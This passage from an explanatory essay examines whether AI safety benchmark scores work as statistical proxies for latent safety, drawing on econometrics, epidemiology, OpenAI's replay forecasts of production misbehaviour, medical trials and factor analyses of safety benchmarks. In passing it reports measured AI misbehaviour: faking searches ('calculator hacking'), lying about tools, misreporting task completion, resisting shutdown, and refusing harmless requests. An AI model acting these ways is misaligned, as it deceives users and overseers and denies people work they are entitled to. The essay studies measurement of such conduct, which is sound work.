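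Aigner's contribution was to count variance as well as bias. Including a score that is correlated with access can make the estimated effect of access less precise. He still recommends including the proxy in a broad range of situations, but not in all of them. For example, suppose that safety had only a tenth of the effect on harm that it has in the running example (γ = −0.2 instead of −2), and that the other causes of harm had a variance of 4. Leaving out the score would bias the estimate by only −0.1. Adding a score with λ = 0.8 would reduce the bias to −0.025 but raise the variance by about a quarter. With fewer than about 100 models, the regression without the score would have the smaller average squared error. With γ = −2, adding the score would reduce both bias and variance. People mostly use a safety score when they think safety matters a lot, so cases where leaving it out is better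 are probably uncommon, although comparisons of fewer than 100 models are common.

A more serious objection is that the assumptions may not hold. Carson (1983), in *On the Use of Ordinal and Dummy Explanatory Variables*, points out that McCallum and Wickens relied on several restrictions on the covariances. Pei and colleagues cite Frost (1979), in *Proxy variables and specification bias*, for the warning that a control may not reduce bias if it is imperfect or if several variables are missing. To illustrate the second problem, suppose that companies in riskier lines of business, such as payments, give their models more access, and that this adds 1 to log harm for each unit of access. The bias from omitted safety is −1, so the two biases cancel and the regression without a score gives the correct answer of 1 by accident. If riskiness is unrelated to safety among models with equal access, adding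 a score with λ = 0.8 reduces the bias from safety but not the bias from riskiness, so the estimate moves to 1.75.

An analyst may care only about whether access raises or lowers harm. With ρ = 0.75, the regression without a score gives −0.5, which has the wrong sign. Under the indicator condition, adding a score corrects the sign if λ is above 0.53. Krasker and Pratt (1986) asked how strongly a proxy must correlate with the true variable to guarantee the correct signs whatever the other unobserved correlations are. That guarantee also covers errors related to access, so it requires a score more strongly correlated with safety.

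### Mismeasured confounders in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have a similar rule. Sander Greenland argued in 1980 that adjusting for a misclassified two-category confounder gives an estimate between the unadjusted one and the truth, as long as the classification errors are unrelated to people's exposure and outcome. Ogburn and VanderWeele note in *On the Nondifferential Misclassification of a Binary Confounder* (2011) that researchers cited this result for three decades without a proof. Hermann Brenner had already shown that it does not hold for confounders with more than two categories, where adjustment can increase the bias or reverse its direction.

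Ogburn and VanderWeele prove the two-category result on the extra condition that the confounder pushes the outcome in the same direction in the exposed and the unexposed. In a case they construct where this condition fails, the true risk ratio is 1.246 and the unadjusted one is 1.244. Adjusting for a classification that catches every true case but wrongly flags a quarter of the rest gives 1.203, which is further from the true value. They illustrate how this could happen with thiazide, a drug that lowers blood pressure in most people but may raise the risk of hypertension in people with type 2 diabetes by making the diabetes worse.

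For a comparison of models with and without a web browser, the condition is that safer models do less harm in both groups. Latent safety should satisfy this almost by definition, but a narrower trait might not. For example, a readiness to refuse could prevent harm in a model that drafts emails but cause it in an unattended agent that abandons a database migration halfway through. Ogburn and VanderWeele show that even when the condition fails, the adjusted estimate lies between the unadjusted one and the truth if the question is how the browser affected the models that have one, rather than its average effect on all models.

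Safety is more plausibly a matter of degree than of two categories, and Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, cover that case for an exposure that is either present or absent. Adjustment is guaranteed to reduce the bias if four things hold:

- average harm moves in one direction as safety rises, with or without the browser;
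- the chance of having a browser also moves in one direction as safety rises;
- given safety, the score is unrelated to both the browser and harm;
- a higher score always points to a safer model, overall and within each group.

Normally distributed error meets the last requirement, and so does a score that sorts models into ordered bands, such as grades from A to E. Error that is occasionally enormous may not meet it, because an extremely high score may then be better evidence of a scoring mistake than of a very safe model. This perhaps happens when a grading script breaks and marks everything as a pass.

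If the assumptions hold, average harm within each group should fall as the score rises, and the share of models with a browser should rise or fall steadily with the score. An analyst can check both patterns, and if either fails in a large data set, at least one assumption is false. Passing both checks does not prove the assumptions. Neither the checks nor the guarantee cover errors that differ between models with and without a browser, which Zhang and Lee leave to future research.

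### The score as an outcome

The same noise does much less damage when the score is the outcome. Suppose researchers assign a new method of safety training to half of a set of models at random. Let T be 1 for the models that receive it and 0 for the others, and let τ be the amount by which the training raises latent safety. The slope from a regression of the score on T is

Cov(T, z)/Var(T) = Cov(T, s)/Var(T) + Cov(T, e)/Var(T) = τ + 0

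When the score is the outcome, its measurement error becomes part of the disturbance. This does not bias the least squares estimate, because the error is unrelated to the training. The indicator condition is therefore enough when the score is used as an outcome, but not when it is used as a control.

Measurement error makes the researchers' estimate less precise. With 50 models in each group, a variance in safety of 1 within each group and τ = 0.5, the standard error would be 0.20 with a perfect score and 0.22 with λ = 0.8. If the score has its own units, so that z = δ0 + δ1·s + e, the slope is δ1·τ. Its sign is right as long as δ1 is positive, but its size is in benchmark points, not units of safety. None of this holds if the new training included the benchmark's questions, since e would then be related to T.

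Pei and colleagues use this asymmetry to test for confounding. Researchers often add a possible confounder as a control and worry less about confounding if the coefficient of interest barely moves. But a noisy control barely moves it even when the confounding is severe. In the running example, controlling for a score with λ = 0.25 changes the estimated effect of access only from 0 to 0.2, which an analyst could take as a sign that safety confounds the estimate very little. Regressing the score on access would give a slope of 0.5 regardless of the noise, and with a reasonable number of models it would show clearly that the models with more access are safer. Pei and colleagues therefore recommend putting the noisy variable on the left-hand side of the equation. This test detects the confounding, but removing it requires an estimate of the error's variance, which a second score could provide.

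### From an effect on the score to an effect on harm

A company that finds its new training raises a safety score usually wants to know how much harm the training will prevent. Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure blood pressure in a trial but care about strokes. Ross Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a substitute outcome is valid if a test for no effect on the substitute is also a valid test for no effect on the true outcome. His main working criterion is that, once the substitute is known, the treatment says nothing more about the true outcome. For a safety score, this means

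E(y | T, z) = E(y | z)

If the training affects harm only by making models safer, this is the proxy condition with T in place of x, so a noisy score fails it. For example, if τ = 0.5, λ = 0.8 within each group, and access is the same for every model, a trained model is on average 0.1 units safer than an untrained model with the same score. This is because the trained group is safer on average, so the same score is more likely to understate a trained model's safety. The trained model's expected log harm is then 0.2 lower, so the score does not capture the whole effect of the training.

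Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, turn Prentice's criterion into an estimation method. They use older data that contain both the short-term measurements and the long-term outcome to predict the outcome from the measurements. They then compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups in a new experiment. In a job-training experiment in California, they found that employment in the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the effect on employment over nine years.

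For the safety training, with access again the same for all models, noise in the score would shrink the slope of harm on the score in the older data from −2 to −2 × 0.8 = −1.6. The index would then give an estimated effect of −1.6 × 0.5 = −0.8, when the true effect is −2 × 0.5 = −1. If access in the older data was correlated with safety, as in the running example, the estimate would be −0.75 even with access in the regression. A company deciding whether to use the training at all may be able to tolerate an underestimate like this, since the sign is right.

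The method also assumes that the relation between score and harm is the same in the older data as in the new experiment, which may not be true across generations of models. And it assumes that the training affects harm only through what the score measures. But companies might respond to safer models by giving them more access. In the running example, training that raises safety by 0.5 lowers log harm by 1 if nothing else changes. If companies then widened access by more than one unit, harm would rise even though the models had become safer, as the score indicated.

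## Whether safety scores track behaviour after release

The first two properties in the short definition of a proxy variable are easier to check than the third. They are that the score relates to real safety and that it helps explain harm the regressors leave unexplained. Nobody can correlate a score with latent safety directly, but researchers can compare a model's test results from before release with its production rate, which is how often a tracked misbehaviour appears in real user traffic afterwards. This requires access to many private conversations, so the most detailed comparison comes from a developer.

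Carroll and ten colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. All four ran in the same product, presumably with broadly similar access to tools. If so, tool access can't explain much of the difference between their production rates, and a score that predicts the difference has something like the second property.

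### Three ways to forecast a production rate

The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as fabricating facts or lying about what a tool returned. For each category, a GPT-5 model with its own grading instructions read the last reply in a conversation and decided whether the misbehaviour was present. The study compares three predictors of the production rate:

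- The first is the failure rate on difficult prompts, which are real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This is the study's nearest equivalent to an ordinary safety benchmark, and according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company uses it for launch decisions. It exists for only nine of the disallowed-content categories.
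- Replay uses ordinary conversations instead. The researchers took a random sample of conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The share of replies that the grader flagged is the forecast. (Replay also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.)
- The previous-rate baseline assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor did.

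The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were "outcome-blinded", meaning the researchers fixed them before looking at the production data. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

| Comparison | Replay | Rival predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of change, 27 changes in disallowed content | 20 right | 16 right (difficult prompts) |
| Direction, the 13 changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 right | 7 right (difficult prompts) |
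| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4, 9 categories | 6 | 3 (difficult prompts) |
| More accurate rate for GPT-5.4, 20 categories | 11 | 9 (previous rate) |
| The 11 of those that changed by at least 1.5 times | 8 | 3 (previous rate) |
| The 9 that changed by less | 3 | 6 (previous rate) |

For changes by a factor of 1.5 or more, difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as a coin toss. Three of the six misses were in extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the test. The test therefore predicted no change, while the production rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Without extremism, difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and replay in 9 of 10, so much of the original gap between the two methods came from this one saturated test.

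Replay did not beat the previous rate overall. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count, averaged the difference between the two predictors' scores over the 20 categories, and got p = 0.66. If coin tosses had decided which predictor came out ahead in each category, replay would have done at least this well 66% of the time. The average gives most weight to common misbehaviours, and a few of them determine the result. Without the fabricated facts category, the average would have favoured replay.

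The previous model's rate predicted well because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. Wooldridge similarly used last year's scrap rate as a proxy for a firm's productivity. If developers published their models' rates of misbehaviour in production, last year's rates might be a better control than a benchmark score for comparing companies. They would be a poor control for comparing successive models from one company, because they cannot reflect improvements in the newer model.

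### Corrections and the largest miss

Carroll gives an unusually full history of the forecasts. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found two errors in the inputs. One had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. In the other, the team had miscopied GPT-5.2's production rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's actual rate was 322.3, so this mistake had made the previous-rate baseline much less accurate.

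| Forecasts | Replay against previous rate (p) | Replay against difficult prompts (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but outcome-blinded | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting the two errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Both corrections counted against the team's own method, so it is unlikely that the team was seeking a favourable answer. But the final figure of 0.047 no longer tests a fixed prediction, and Carroll says readers should not treat it as confirmatory. The forecasts the team made before the release did not clearly beat either rival.

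The largest miss was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three. The researchers traced their largest errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where any departure from its production rates had to come from differences between the simulated and real environments. They found that a perfectly faithful environment would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold. The miss was therefore mainly an engineering failure, probably because the replays ran through different software from the live product, and the team says it has since fixed this. It still matters for the running example because calculator hacking depends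 on a tool, and tool access is the regressor.

### One calibration by hand

A failure rate on difficult prompts is not itself a forecast of a production rate. Testers choose the prompts because they cause trouble, so a model may fail 10% of them and misbehave in only 0.01% of ordinary replies. To convert one into the other, the researchers fitted a straight line for each category on a log scale:

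log(production rate) = α·log(failure rate) + β

They fitted it to the three earlier models and then read off the value for GPT-5.4. Two of the nine categories show how this worked:

| Model | Hate: failures on difficult prompts | Hate: production rate per 100,000 | Violent wrongdoing: failures on difficult prompts | Violent wrongdoing: production rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
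| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 2.9% | 15.9 |

For hate, the natural logs of the first three failure rates are 2.46, 2.77 and 0.74, with an average of 1.99. The logs of the production rates are 2.43, 3.64 and 2.88, with an average of 2.98. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the deviations from these averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations in the failure rates:

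α = 0.38 / 2.38 = 0.16

GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the prompts, and the log of 5.7 is 1.74. The prediction is therefore

2.98 + 0.16 × (1.74 − 1.99) = 2.94

and e^2.94 is about 19 per 100,000. (The published estimate is 18.6, because the researchers used exact counts and a small adjustment that keeps zeros from breaking the logs.) The realised rate was 39, roughly double.

A slope of 0.16 means that a model with twice the failure rate on the test should have a production rate only about 12% higher, so under this fit the test is nearly uninformative about hate in production. The slope is low because the failure rate fell by more than 80% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, while the production rate rose by more than half.

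For violent wrongdoing, the same steps give a slope of −0.6, meaning that models that failed more of the difficult prompts helped with such requests less often in real use. The line predicts a rate of about 24 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 15.9. An analyst who took this slope at face value would conclude that a worse test score indicates a safer model.

Neither slope deserves much weight. A line has two parameters, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating its error. The usual 95% interval for the slope runs from about −6.6 to 7 for hate and from −4.3 to 3.1 for violent wrongdoing. The data are therefore compatible with test scores that track behaviour after release closely, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

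### Why the pooled correlation is the wrong figure

Carroll also reports that replay forecasts and production rates correlated at 0.91 on the log scale. This is weaker evidence for the first property than it seems, because the correlation pools 60 pairs, one for each of 20 categories in each of three releases, and most of the variation is between categories. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 2, a ratio of nearly 150. By comparison, no category's rate changed by more than a factor of six from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

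Write the log production rate for category c and model m as

a(c) + b(c, m)

where a is the category's average over all models and b is how far a particular model departs from it. A forecaster who knew every category's average, and nothing whatever about the models, would predict a(c) each time. The pooled correlation would be

√[Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(b))]

If the category averages (a) had a standard deviation of 1.5 and the models' departures from them (b) had a standard deviation of 0.5, a forecast based only on the category averages would have a pooled correlation of √(2.25/2.5), or about 0.95. But it would give every model the same forecast within a category. The pooled correlation mostly reflects a, which any sensible test will pick up. Confounding in the running example comes from differences in safety between models, so a control has to capture b.

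The study's figures for GPT-5.4 support this. Across the 20 categories, the log of the replay forecast correlates at 0.88 with the log of the realised rate. Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, which requires no testing of GPT-5.4, gives a correlation of 0.87.

A better check is to correlate the changes that replay predicted with the changes that happened. Measured from GPT-5.2's rates on the log scale, the two have a correlation of 0.39, or 0.73 without calculator hacking. Replay therefore seems to contain information about how models differ, though one poorly predicted category can hide much of it. Both correlations are probably a little too high, because noise in GPT-5.2's rates shifts the predicted and actual changes in the same direction.

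In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ranked five OpenAI models within each category, once by a replay-based score and once by production rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57 over 18 categories, and a permutation test put the probability of getting such a result by chance at about 1 in 50,000. For the difficult prompts, the same calculation with four models gives an average of 0.35 over the eight categories in which failure rates varied, with individual values from −0.8 to 0.8. With so few models, each of these values is close to meaningless on its own, and even the average could be mostly due to chance.

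If each correlation were the correlation between a score and latent safety, and the score met the indicator condition, then adjusting for the score in the running example would leave about 22% of the bias at a correlation of 0.91 and about 73% at 0.57. These figures are only a rough guide. The 73% may be too high, because noise in the production rates lowers the correlation. The two correlations also come from different conversations, so pooling is not the only reason they differ.

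### Replaying public conversations

The 0.57 comes from a test that outsiders could run. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which volunteers shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, and compared the results with OpenAI's private production rates. The pooled correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for recent private conversations, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. In a similar exercise with three of the models, Carroll used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less and was right in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

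A score from old public chats is loosely related to behaviour in use. The graders used a model's private reasoning to judge some kinds of dishonesty, but outside evaluators usually can't read it. Hiding that reasoning raised the average error for those kinds only slightly, from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold.

Errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll mark as most relevant to agentic work than in the other categories. The six include lying about tools, misrepresenting whether a task is complete and promising to work in the background. Most WildChat conversations are short exchanges without tools, so they contain little that would provoke an agent's typical failures. The production data also came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agentic conversations than a coding product would. The evidence is weakest for agents, and an analyst studying the effect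 of tool access needs a score that works for them.

Sheahan and Carroll then looked beyond OpenAI's models, replaying 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and using GPT-5.4 to flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long conversations designed to draw out deception, sabotage of oversight and other serious misconduct. Ranking these 11 models by how often their replies were flagged gave almost the same order as ranking them by Petri score, with a rank correlation of 0.973 and agreement on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

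The similar rankings are surprising because the two tests have so little in common. In 3% of the WildChat sample, for example, the user only said hello. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't choose between them. Everyday conversations may reveal a broad tendency towards safety that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly, in which case neither test provides much evidence about serious misconduct. A third possibility is that both sets of scores follow a similar trend from older to newer models, which would align the rankings even if the tests measured different things. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI models, although switching to a different OpenAI judge barely changed the order.

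Whichever explanation is right, the 0.973 correlation is between two tests. For most of these models, nobody outside the developer has a production rate to compare with either score, so the correlation cannot show that the scores track behaviour in use.

### What a production rate counts

A language model measures the production rate, and in Carroll's study the same graders judged both the replays and the live traffic. If a grader misses the way one model disguises false claims, it will do so in both places, and the forecast will look accurate although both figures are too low. OpenAI had validated the graders for its earlier safety reports, but shared errors could still make a test seem to track safety better than it does.

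The rate counts instances of misbehaviour but doesn't record whether anyone was harmed. One case of calculator hacking and one set of usable instructions for an attack each count once in their categories. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The study of live traffic also excluded business accounts, coding agents and companies that build on OpenAI's models, the settings where a model is likely to have the most access to tools.

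The rate can also change over time for the same model. Carroll found that the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week within one deployment than it did between models, although changes to the models' standing instructions may have contributed. As noise in the outcome, this variation would only reduce precision, unless it is related to access or to the model itself.

The mix of requests a model receives after release can depend on the model itself if users respond to how good it is. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the second writes far more excellent ones. On difficult requests, the first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 70%. Users who receive an excellent draft send a difficult request next, while those who receive a merely usable one send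 another routine request. After two rounds, the first model has a success rate of about 87% and the second 81%, even though the second is at least as good at every task. The second model would therefore rank higher on a test with fixed prompts but lower in live traffic, and both measurements would be correct.

People could trust a more careful model with riskier work, and the production rate would then understate how much safer the model is. This was probably not the main problem in the GPT-5 series. When researchers tested GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own, the estimated rates differed by much less than the largest forecast errors. But people's requests would change much more with a move from a chatbot to an agent that can spend money than with the next model in a series.

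### Medical systems and their users

Outside OpenAI, few researchers have compared scores with outcomes after release. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a review of 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, concludes that developers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they supposedly represent. Medicine has some of the best evidence, because medical researchers are used to running trials.

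In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran four published safety tests on Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, and then examined 20,000 real conversations with it. On test questions about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave unsuitable answers between 0.4% and 11.3% of the time, depending on the test. Among the real conversations, reviewers found three (0.015%) in which a user mentioned self-harm and Ash offered no crisis resources.

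Much of this gap arises because the tests contain only risky requests, whereas most conversations contain none, and because the researchers tested the chatbot without the separate safeguard that monitors live conversations. Clinicians read only the conversations that automatic screening had flagged, so the true number of failures could be higher. Several of the authors also work for the company that makes Ash. A difference in level would not matter if the scores were used as a control variable, as long as systems with better scores did less harm. The study can't show whether they do, because it has live data for only one system. It does show that two of the four tests were saturated or nearly so.

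The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another medical study, of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. This is evidence that a high score does not guarantee safety, though scores could still track it well.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether scores predict results. In the study, 1,298 people in the UK read descriptions of everyday medical problems and were asked what might be wrong and what kind of care was needed. Some could consult one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%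 of cases, which was worse than the group without a model. Users often left out important symptoms and often failed to pick out the right suggestion when the model made one.

Two kinds of test failed to anticipate this. Scores on medical licensing exam questions, matched to each scenario by topic, were largely unrelated to how people fared with the models. The researchers also replaced the human participants with simulated ones, played by another language model. For naming conditions, the slopes of real results on simulated results were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for the three models, where 1 would mean that the two moved together. These slopes compare scenarios within one model, so like the pooled correlation they do not directly measure differences between models. The little evidence on those differences is discouraging. Command R+ did worst of the three when given the full description (90.8%,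 against 94.7% and 99.2%) but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with people (73%, against 66% and 67%). The margins of error in the conversations were about six points each, so the reversal may be chance. The models date from 2024, and the participants were not really ill.

Simulated users seem to be easier to work with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, which could change how often the agent succeeded. This could distort safety scores more than ordinary noise would if some models depend more than others on a cooperative user.

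Two studies from Kenya, by overlapping teams, together measure benchmark scores and patients' health. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026), senior doctors rated answers to 507 written cases without knowing who had produced them. On a five-point scale for how unlikely the advice was to cause harm, five language models averaged between 4.5 and 4.8, and local clinicians averaged 3.7. If these scores predict patients' health, clinics that used such a model should have had noticeably fewer bad outcomes.

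In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a tool of this kind in 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who are mid-level practitioners, to work with or without it, and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is consistent with both a useful reduction and no reduction. The officers with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, so the tool would have looked clearly successful if only the notes had been evaluated.

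The two studies do not contradict each other. The study of written cases compared models with clinicians, most of them doctors in their first year of practice, while the trial compared clinical officers with and without the tool's help. The officers also decided whether to follow the model's advice, so even a perfect measure of the model's safety would have explained little of what happened to patients in the trial. In 1,000 consultations where the tool had raised its most serious kind of alert, the officers fully followed the advice in only 195, although reviewers judged more than 90% of the advice to be safe and appropriate.

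Serious injuries were rarer still, with 27 hospitalisations and 6 deaths in the whole trial. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. That estimate is for comparing one tool with no tool. A study would need more patients to rank several models by the injuries they cause and check a safety score against that ranking.

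## Which aspects of safety a score captures

A model can refuse every request for help with a crime and still invent facts or misreport what a tool returned. The running example treats safety as one number, so a score can only measure it more or less accurately. If safety has several parts that vary separately, a score could measure one of them perfectly and still leave most of the confounding, because tool access may depend on the other parts.

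### Item response theory

Item response theory is a set of statistical methods from educational testing that estimates both how able the test-takers are and how informative each question is. Its most common form for safety tests gives each model an ability θ and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that the model handles the item safely is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

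A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. The item's discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance changes with ability near that point. On an item with a = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and a model one unit below passes 27%. On an item with a = 3, they pass 95% and 5% of the time, so this item separates the two models much better. A plain pass rate counts both items equally, while an ability estimate gives more weight to the item with a = 3.

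Estimating ability with item response theory helps most near the top of the scale. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 95% on a 1,000-item benchmark, and that those models' abilities ranged from 1.2 to 6.1. Part of this spread is only a change of scale, since a rise from 95.7% to 99.9% cuts failures from 43 to one. Ability and pass rate ranked the models almost identically on all six benchmarks in the paper, so an analyst mainly gains a better scale rather than new information.

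### Eight benchmarks and three factors

The formula gives each model a single ability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tests whether one ability could account for results on eight safety benchmarks. The researchers collected answers from up to 192 models and estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete results, they ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that would produce the correlations between benchmarks.

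One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors after the benchmarks that defined them.

| Factor | Benchmarks | How the answers were graded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | by a language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | by a classifier or a text-similarity model |
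| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | by matching set phrases |

Refusal strictness had a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm but only 0.01 with truthfulness, so it is almost no use for predicting how truthful a model is. Models that did well on AHB, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when the writing style changes, tended to do worse on TruthfulQA (a correlation of −0.56).

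OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that sound harmful, and a model scores well by answering them. Scores on it correlated negatively with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A developer could therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones.

The last column of the table shows that the factors line up exactly with the grading methods, so some of what separates them may come from the graders. Different grading methods could also have hidden a real correlation between refusal and truthfulness. But a shared grader can't easily explain the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard. A language model graded those tests too, which would normally push their scores in the same direction. The researchers are confident that there are at least two factors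 but less certain about the third.

### What a partial score does to the estimate

Suppose that safety consists of a part m, which the score measures perfectly, and a part n, which it misses. Each has a variance of 1 and lowers log harm by 1 per unit:

y = x − m − n + u

Let both parts have a correlation of 0.5 with access. The regression without a score then gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as in the running example. Once the score is in the regression, m causes no more bias. The remaining bias is −1, the effect of n, multiplied by π, the slope on access when access and the score together predict n. With all variances equal to 1, that slope is

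π = (ρxn − φ·ρxm) / (1 − ρxm²)

where ρxm and ρxn are the correlations of access with each part and φ is the correlation between the parts. Putting in 0.5 for both gives

π = (0.5 − 0.5φ) / 0.75 = (2/3)(1 − φ)

The true effect of access here is 1. If the parts are as closely related as refusal strictness and contextual harm (φ = 0.65), π is 0.23 and the estimated effect is 0.77. If they are as weakly related as refusal strictness and truthfulness (φ = 0.01), π is 0.66 and the estimate is 0.34.

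A perfect measure of half of safety removes only a third of the bias because controlling for m worsens the bias due to n, which goes from −0.5 to −0.66. Holding m fixed removes a quarter of the variation in access, but almost none of the variation that access shares with n, so the remaining variation is more closely tied to n. *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking*, a paper on observational studies, examines this and other ways a control can increase bias.

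Adding a score can unmask a bias by removing another bias that had been cancelling it, as in the earlier example of riskier lines of business. Biases from two parts of safety can cancel in the same way. Suppose companies give more tools to models that refuse less, because customers dislike refusals, and also to models that are more truthful. If the correlations with access are −0.3 for refusal and 0.3 for truthfulness, with φ = 0.01, adding a perfect refusal score moves the estimate from the correct value of 1 to 0.67.

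A score that measures only part of safety can also remove all of the confounding. The slope π is zero when ρxn = φ·ρxm, meaning access is related to n only through m. For example, if companies granted tool access purely by how well a model refuses harmful requests, controlling for a refusal score would be enough, even though the score doesn't measure truthfulness. This is the proxy condition applied to the part of safety that the score leaves out. An analyst therefore has to work out which traits companies considered when granting access, and which of those affect the harm in question. If the outcome is money lost to fraud, it probably doesn't matter that a score misses a model's tendency to reproduce copyrighted lyrics.

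### Averages over several kinds of safety

Many published scores are averages over tests of different things, which makes them hard to interpret but not necessarily bad controls. In the example, harm depends on m + n, so a score that measured m + n would give an estimate of exactly 1, however weakly m and n were related. A score is a worse control when the weights in the average differ from the effects of m and n on harm. The table below includes a suite in which three of the four tests measure m and one measures n.

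| What the score measures | Estimate if φ = 0.65 | Estimate if φ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0 | 0 |
| m only | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| m and n, weighted 3 to 1 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| m and n, weighted equally | 1 | 1 |

(With several unrelated parts, an analyst could also enter several scores as separate controls, which avoids having to choose the weights.)

Suites tend to give the most weight to whatever researchers have written the most tests for. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, five of the eight benchmarks are meant to test refusal of harmful requests. The direction of each test also matters. A plain average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard combines two tests that reward refusing with one that rewards answering, so part of the signal cancels out. In that paper, reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores raised the average correlation among the three from −0.18 to 0.78. Reversing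 them makes sense if the outcome is harm done with a model's help, but less sense if it includes harm to people the model wrongly turned away, such as a patient asking about a safe dose.

### How closely the parts of safety move together

Everything above depends on φ, and estimates of it vary widely. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours, from flattery to sabotage, and found an average correlation of 0.54 between behaviours. A single component explained 60.2% of the variance, against 7.8% for the next one. The paper compares this component to the general factor in human intelligence research. Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −0.11, so a model's general score contains almost no information about whether it would resist being shut down.

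*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker relations between alignment evaluations. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation was 0.107, and the first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance. In the two-part calculation, lowering the correlation from 0.54 to 0.107 reduces the estimated effect of access from 0.69 to 0.40.

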